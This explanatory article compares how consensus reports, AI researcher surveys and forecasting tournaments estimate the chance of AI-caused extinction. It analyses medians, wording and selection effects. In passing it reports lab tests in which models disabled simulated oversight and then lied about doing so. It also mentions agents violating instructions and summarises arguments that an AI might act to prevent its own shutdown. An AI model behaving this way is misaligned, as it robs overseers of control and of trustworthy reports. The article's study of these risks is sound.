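# How large is the extreme risk from AI? Consensus reports, researcher surveys and forecasters compared

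## What the consensus reports say about extreme AI risk

Extreme risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems bring about human extinction or something comparable. The International AI Safety Report, whose advisers include nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, says that expert opinion on the size of this risk "varies greatly" and gives no number. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median answer of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The survey median is about thirteen times the superforecasters' median, although the two questions describe slightly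 different events.

All three statements concern a tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 15.2% because the 60% answer pulls it up. These five estimates of the same probability form a distribution of opinion. Each researcher also has a distribution of outcomes, the probabilities they assign to the possible futures. The middle researcher might give 5% to catastrophe, 25% to serious harm from which society recovers, and 70% to no lasting harm.

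People use the word "uncertainty" both for disagreement among experts and for not knowing what will happen. If five researchers all put the risk at 5%, they would agree and still not know what will happen. The phrase "experts disagree" means only that their answers differ, without specifying what the answers are or how far apart they are.

### Who writes the reports and who stands behind them

In a consensus report, a large panel of experts with an official mandate summarises the evidence, including where experts disagree. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 with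 guidance from over 100.

A team of more than thirty people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to three groups: an advisory panel with nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

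Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, in session with the scientists, and can object to any sentence. The International AI Safety Report also receives comments, but its writers are free to set them aside. Its wording therefore reflects the judgement of the writing team and the chair, and a change of wording between two editions is weak evidence that expert opinion has changed.

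### Two descriptions of the same disagreement

Both editions have a chapter on loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Both note that some experts take seriously the possibility that humanity ends up marginalised or extinct, but they describe the disagreement about likelihood differently.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regaining control | "no clear path" | "either extremely costly or impossible" (chapter); "no clear path" (executive summary) |
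| Groups of experts | Some find loss of control "implausible", some find it "likely to occur", and some see a "modest-likelihood risk" that warrants attention because of its severity | Some find it "implausible"; others find it "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity" |
| Period | "within the next several years" (executive summary) | None |
| Executive summary | Names all three groups | Omits the disagreement |
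| Sources for the disagreement | None | Two surveys, without their figures |

The 2026 key message no longer separately mentions the group that thought loss of control "likely to occur". The new sentence is still compatible with the old one, since anyone who expects loss of control presumably also thinks it merits attention, but readers can infer less from it. "Likely" ordinarily means more probable than not, so readers of the 2025 edition could conclude that at least some experts put the chance above one half and, going by the executive summary, that they did so for the next several years. The 2026 wording doesn't support that conclusion. When the possible outcome is human extinction, a 1% chance is enough to merit attention, so the group that thinks loss of control merits attention could include people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90%.

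If the imaginary researcher who answered 60% had answered 10% instead, the median of the five answers would stay at 5%, but the mean would fall from 15.2% to 5.2%. The 2026 wording fits both sets of answers equally well, while the 2025 wording fits only the first, because nobody in the second set thinks a catastrophe is likely. The 2026 wording therefore leaves out some information that the 2025 wording gave about the highest estimates, which affect the mean most.

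The 2025 report's division of opinion into three groups conveyed little information, because the report gave no sizes for the groups and cited nobody in support of them. "Some consider it likely" could have meant two people or half the field. The 2026 definition of loss of control, in the chapter itself, is also somewhat stricter. It requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while the 2025 definition required only that there be no clear way back. Someone whose beliefs had not changed could reasonably give the 2026 version a lower probability.

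Views on how likely loss of control is don't translate directly into a probability of extinction, because someone could consistently think loss of control likely and extinction very unlikely. The International AI Safety Report 2025 points out that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and compares it with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

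### Why the estimates can lie so far apart

The 2025 report comes closest to a quantified judgement in a conditional statement. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will acquire the capabilities for loss of control within several years; if progress is slower, such capabilities are unlikely in that period. The report gives no probability for extremely rapid progress, so it leaves open how likely these capabilities are overall.

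Bengio and colleagues break the problem into three conditions. AI systems must develop capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must also tend to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone instructs them to or because training gave them goals that nobody intended. And people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, enough access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to these three conditions.

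They do not multiply the conditions together, but a rough calculation shows how the gap between estimates can arise. Call the conditions *C*, *H* and *D*, for capability, harmful propensity and deployment. The chance that all three hold is

P(*C*) × P(*H*, given *C*) × P(*D*, given *C* and *H*).

Somebody who answers 50%, 40% and 25% arrives at 5%. Somebody who answers 23%, 18% and 11%, a little under half as much each time, arrives at about 0.5%. The two would hardly seem far apart in a conversation about any single condition, and yet their final answers differ tenfold. (The product is the chance that the conditions are in place, which is an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe through this route.)

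Evidence on the first condition goes out of date fastest. The January 2025 edition reported broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The February 2026 edition made the same judgement, based on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, succeeded around 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take a human expert about half an hour. In laboratory tests, some models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. The 2026 judgement describes the systems of late 2025, and models have advanced since.

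### Numbers for capabilities but none for loss of control

The 2026 edition gives no probability for loss of control, though it does print forecasts on other subjects. In the foreword, Bengio presents forecasts and scenarios as one of its improvements. For example, experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

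Bengio and colleagues also report a second forecast, about the speed of AI research. Forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues write that automating AI research could accelerate loss-of-control scenarios, so this question is closely related to the one about loss of control. Since they gave each group's estimate for a speculative question from a pilot study, they could have done the same for loss of control.

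Elsewhere, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), they set out four paths for AI up to 2030, from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible but don't estimate how likely each one is.

One key evidence gap the report names for loss of control is a "lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation" about how the relevant capabilities and propensities will develop. These are inputs to any estimate of catastrophe, so filling the gap would not by itself produce a final probability. The gap does explain why a careful panel might hesitate to endorse a number of its own, but the panel could still have reported other people's estimates, which were available.

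The sentence "Experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios" cites Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts on why they disagree about existential risk, and the report by Katja Grace and colleagues on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which is the source of the 5% median. The chapter does not give that figure, so a policymaker would have to follow the second reference to find it. The further references, six for the view that extinction-level outcomes are plausible and four for the view that they are not, are mostly works of argument. Judging by their titles, two of the four sceptical ones are reviews of sceptical arguments. The number of references for each view does not indicate how many experts hold it.

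The chapter also cites the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, as a source on the history of the concern. That document presents a consensus on which research problems deserve work, and people can agree on those while holding very different views of the danger.

### The United Nations panel

The most recent consensus report is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The members affirm a "broad consensus" on the text, though no member has to endorse every point. Their mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement.

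The panel expresses more alarm about loss of control than the February edition does, but is no more quantitative. It writes that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. The panel doesn't say how large the risk is, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would fit its statement, as would a rise from 5% to 30%. It also warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without saying how likely they are. Its examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and biological misuse, but not loss of control.

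The panel does give numbers for economics. It contrasts estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises about tenfold. It also gives the median from a large survey of economists and others, and reports that the experts disagree mostly about the effects of a given pace of AI progress, and much less about the pace itself. The panel also reports a best FrontierMath score of 88% in 2026 on the first three tiers of the test, already above the level that the forecasters in the February edition had given even odds of reaching by 2030.

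The most widely repeated sentence from the launch comes from a press release, not the panel's text. In the release, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 1 July, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. The panel's text makes a narrower claim: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It adds that cases of such violations are accumulating. Researchers have already observed agents disobeying instructions, but a catastrophe would require much more to go wrong.

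Bengio's remark is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe, so it does not show that the panel considers catastrophe probable. To guarantee that an event will not happen, somebody has to show that its probability is zero, or at least negligible. Scientists could not give that guarantee if the chance of catastrophe were 0.38%, 5% or 90%. The remark would hold even if catastrophe were impossible but nobody could yet prove it. Ressa's comment in the same release, that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are "too high", also depends on how much risk a person is prepared to accept, and many people would call a 0.38% chance of extinction too high.

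Some coverage did not clearly separate the panel's warnings from those of its co-chair, Bengio. A Reuters story, published by Business Standard as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), opened by presenting the lack of a guarantee against catastrophe as a warning from the panel, and quoted Bengio only further down. UN News' *The science is here* more accurately attributes the remark to Bengio and puts the sentence about agents that violate instructions in a separate list of the panel's warnings.

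## What AI researchers say when asked for a number

The 2026 International AI Safety Report refers to a 5% median without stating the number. The figure comes from AI Impacts, which asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the 2023 survey closed.

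### Invitations, payment and random assignment

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it invited everyone it could find who had published at those two conferences, at three others or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. Of these, 95% finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

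In its 2023 invitation, AI Impacts described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It first sent the invitation to two groups of about a thousand people each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. The survey took about 16 minutes.

No respondent saw all the questions. Everyone was asked one question about the overall impact of advanced AI and, near the end, one of three versions of a question about extinction. Half got the general version and a quarter got each of the other two. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered the question about overall impact and 95% answered some version of the extinction question, so the smaller numbers of answers to each version don't show that most people skipped the subject, as some critics have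 thought. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording or from chance.

### Four questions about the worst outcome

The general version of the question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second version specifies the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

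For the overall-impact question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
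|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 149 | 5% | chart only | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Same, through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | chart only | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Same as general, within 100 years | no such question | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The journal article shows the mean answers to the three extinction questions only as bars in a chart. The 2023 values in the table come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

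Adding the 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by 1.8 points. Some fall is expected, since the limit excludes later events, but the answers varied so much that a difference this small between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. If taken at face value, the two means put about nine tenths of the risk within the next hundred years. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were forecasting to 2100, so the difference in time limits can explain only a small part of the gap between the researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

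Naming loss of control in the question raised the median answer from 5% to 10%, and the mean to 19.4%. The higher answers are harder to defend, because extinction through human inability to control AI is one kind of extinction through AI advances and so cannot be more probable than all kinds together. The difference in means is nearly three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between such groups), assuming answers vary about equally under each wording, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps respondents found a catastrophe easier to imagine when the question supplied a mechanism.

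The same people's answers also changed with the form of the question. Everyone who answered an extinction question had already answered the one on overall impact, where the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. One would expect a higher number than for extinction, because the category is broader and the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have held the highest answers down. The median was 5% on both the overall-impact question and the general extinction question, which suggests that it depends less on the form of the question than the mean does.

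### The shape of the answers

Answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 responses and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. About one respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and their answers contribute at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The 53% who answered below 10% contribute at most 5.3 points, so at least two thirds of the mean comes from the other 47%.

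Most individual researchers are unsure how good or bad the outcome will be, and they disagree with each other about how likely each extreme is. They don't divide into one camp that expects doom and another that dismisses it. On the overall-impact question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

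Researchers' highest estimates of the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes have changed more over the years than the median, which was 5% in all three survey rounds. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the share of respondents giving such outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

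### Objections to the survey

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 never answered. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggests that those who do answer such surveys tend to be junior, or keen to have their voices heard. She is right about seniority: researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They gave much the same answers, though. On the overall-impact question, 59% of them gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. (Among people with twenty or more years in their field it was 48%.)

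The headline median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment did not come from worried enthusiasts keen to be heard. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among those who had thought about the matter little or very little.

This check cannot detect people who stayed away because they reject the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Nobody knows how many others declined for that reason, but it would not take many to change the result. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if 48% of the non-respondents would have given at least 5% on the overall-impact question, compared with 58% of the respondents. There is some evidence that the median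 could be that low. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which another team questioned researchers from the same two conferences as in 2022. It had a somewhat higher response rate (about 20%) and a median of 2% for the same "extremely bad" category.

Even if every non-respondent would have answered zero to the general question, about 7% of all the researchers invited would still put the risk at 10% or more. That would be a minority view in the field, but well over a thousand people would hold it.

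Dietterich objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. The overall-impact question makes that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not. A researcher who thinks such machines will never exist could answer zero to those, and the median on the general version was still 5%. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

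Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and regretted it, objects that the questions don't specify how humanity would die out. The one version that points to a mechanism drew higher answers, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered them.

The wording has a serious fault, which AI Impacts acknowledges. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two different outcomes, and the answers don't show how respondents divided their 5% between the two. Some respondents wrote comments that mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The survey contains no median for extinction alone, which could not be higher than 5% and might be much lower. Scientific American nevertheless describes headlines about a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

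People who rarely deal in small probabilities may write a round number such as 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and might accept one in a million if somebody suggested it. AI Impacts replies that a person whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. It adds that the many answers of 10% and above can hardly all be failed attempts at a tiny fraction. Rounding to whole numbers therefore doesn't explain the median. This reply is weaker against the possibility that respondents had no particular number in mind and chose 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible". College graduates in the 2022 tournament gave far lower answers after seeing examples of rare events, and Grace and colleagues accept that researchers might be affected similarly.

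Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis", and they plainly can't in a 16-minute survey on many subjects. But the median was 9% among those who had thought about the matter a lot or a great deal, against 5% among those who had thought about it little. If haste were inflating the numbers, one would expect the opposite. The difference counts against dismissing the survey's estimates as what people say before they have considered the question, though it doesn't show that reflection leads to a higher estimate, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough estimates that call for dedicated analysis.

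The last objection is the hardest to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. Their respondents are experts in AI research but have no record of forecasting it well. Their inconsistent answers to two similar questions are good evidence of this. Respondents collectively gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That works when people's errors are independent and cancel out, but researchers who read the same papers and follow the same news probably share some errors.

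AI Impacts has a better defence, which is that the survey shows whether people who work in AI worry about extinction. Some do, though people used to say that nobody did. The survey measures what researchers think fairly well, with some doubt about the exact median. It is a weak measure of the risk itself, and a larger sample would not have made it much stronger.

### A survey that asked about worries

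O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty". In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take an unpaid survey and analysed 4,260 completed responses. That is about 4% of those invited, so self-selection is at least as much of a concern here as in the AI Impacts surveys.

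One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and the alignment and control of AI systems for 4.0%. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The main coder presented the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

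The subtitle overstates the finding. The 3.4% is the share of researchers who named extinction or something like it as their greatest worry, while the 5% is the median estimate of how likely it is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks large-scale misinformation is nearly certain may well write "misinformation" if asked for only one worry. All 3,718 respondents could have given extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same combination in 2023, when 86% of those who rated a list of possible harms said AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any item, while the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

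So the two surveys are compatible and complement each other. O'Donovan and colleagues show that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern, and the written answers give some idea of what is. Their complaint that probabilities conceal diversity is hard to reconcile with answers ranging from 0% to 70%, though the numbers do conceal people's reasons. They also found that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which supports Dietterich's point that researchers don't all take it for granted.

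### Statements from 2026

The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI Impacts had not yet released its 2024 results when it published the FAQ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" by AI in autonomy, in hacking and in speeding up AI research. Researchers may now give higher numbers, but faster progress alone is not enough to infer this, because the median risk estimate did not rise between 2022 and 2023 even though expected timing shifted by thirteen years.

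In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). The same month Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

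These people know the newest systems far better than most of the 2023 respondents could. But they chose to speak, and researchers who see little danger have less reason to resign or make an announcement, so their statements don't show how common such views are. Christiano's first statement is also conditional, and "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%. Even a number can be hard to interpret. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a "10%" chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

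In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. This is not independent evidence, because the models have probably learned from the published surveys and from writing about them.

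## Why superforecasters gave far lower numbers

The AI Impacts respondents worked alone and had about 15 minutes to cover many subjects. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had four months, opponents to argue with, and a chance to win money by arguing well. The tournament hardly reduced the disagreement about AI risk, which suggests that neither haste nor unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments was the main cause.

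### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 were experts on various threats to humanity and 89 were superforecasters. (Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses these numbers, which must be a slip, since the post's own tables include 88 superforecasters.) According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters earn the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is mostly in geopolitics and economics.

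Participants first made forecasts alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later, it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The merged groups debated the questions again, and everyone submitted a new individual forecast. Teams also wrote up the main arguments on each side, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

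In 2022, the institute could not reward participants for being right about 2100, so for questions that went beyond 2030 it asked them for their own forecast and a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This method, called reciprocal scoring, measures how well people know other forecasters' views. There is little evidence yet on whether it also identifies people who are accurate over decades.

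The institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. A future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose their power to AI would count as a bad outcome in the AI Impacts survey, but as neither a catastrophe nor extinction in the XPT.

### The medians

The figures for all causes in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for AI from Hadshar.

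| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

In the expert column, the figures for all causes come from every kind of expert in the tournament, while the AI figures come only from AI specialists. Dividing 3% by 6% therefore doesn't show that experts attribute half of all extinction risk to AI. The 3% is also the median of only 29 answers.

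Superforecasters still considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The relative gap between the groups also narrows for later dates. The AI experts put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. The difference is about 37-fold for extinction by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and about eightfold for extinction by 2100.

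### What the two sides argued

Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be difficult in practice. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. People would also defend themselves, and AI might improve security as well as weaken it. Participants with high estimates replied that AI could use many means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and may need to succeed only once. They argued that an AI system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that humans need to survive.

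They also disagreed about what people would do. One side expected governments to regulate AI effectively and companies to keep it out of critical systems because of the danger. The other expected companies to give AI control of those systems because it would run them much more efficiently.

The argument about remote populations explains little of the eightfold gap in extinction forecasts, because most of that gap was already present in the forecasts of whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The median forecasts imply that about a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction according to AI experts (3% out of 12%), and a little under a fifth according to superforecasters (0.38% out of 2.13%). These fractions are close, but they are rough because a ratio of medians need not match any individual's ratio.

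### Months of debate and little movement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and that this is easier when nobody will be proved wrong for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried others were.

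That may be right, though people can also fail to converge without being biased. If two careful people start with very different views and then see evidence that hardly favours either, they will still disagree.

The XPT may also have been a poor setting for changing minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants recall waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous team-mates. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

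In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven "concerned" domain experts, holding video calls as well as written discussions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

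Both groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

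Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, so the figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show what experts and superforecasters typically think.

### Selection

People who think AI might end humanity are more likely to take jobs studying that possibility, and then to count as experts on it. The XPT has some evidence of this. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. The 2023 project found its concerned participants through referrals from that movement and from staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy.

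Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowing a lot about AI would not make someone more worried about nuclear war, so part of the difference probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

Selection can't be the whole explanation. AI Impacts invited researchers because they had published at AI conferences, and their median estimate was 5%, though for a broader question. Skilled forecasters don't always give very low numbers either. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, Hadshar lists a forecast of 1.9% from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, five times the XPT superforecasters' median.

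### Base rates and worldviews

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started instead from cases where a more intelligent species arrived, as humans did on most continents, and less intelligent ones, such as large mammals, often died out.

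Both groups reasoned from the past, and a good forecasting record doesn't show which precedent fits AI. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments.

The institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points on average.

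### Expectations of AI progress

In the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the chance of AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. An expectation that AI will remain weak therefore does not seem to explain the superforecasters' low numbers.

The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. A cut-off of 2100 therefore excludes much of the harm the sceptics expect, whereas a similar limit made little difference to the AI Impacts respondents' answers.

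The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes forecasts of a threefold speed-up, which experts gave a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. These forecasts come from a pilot study, described in METR (2025), with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects raises the experts' median only slightly, to 20.5%, and raises the superforecasters' median to almost the same level.

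The same people disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, but the gap did not close. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few participants, but the pattern matches the one in the 2023 project.

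Hadshar reports that XPT superforecasters raised their extinction forecasts from 0.225% to 1% by 2100 when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. However, the institute also changed the question. The 0.225% is for extinction caused by AI, whereas the later question was about human extinction with no cause given. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so the increase may come entirely from the wording and not from the assumption about AGI's timing.

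### Two per cent or one in thirty million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

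The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than before. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The lower numbers are not necessarily closer to what people believe. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times the graduates' figure for all causes combined. Examples as low as 1 in 10 million may have lowered the graduates' answers, just as a percentage scale raises them. More likely, most of the graduates had no particular number in mind and based their answers on the form's scale and examples.

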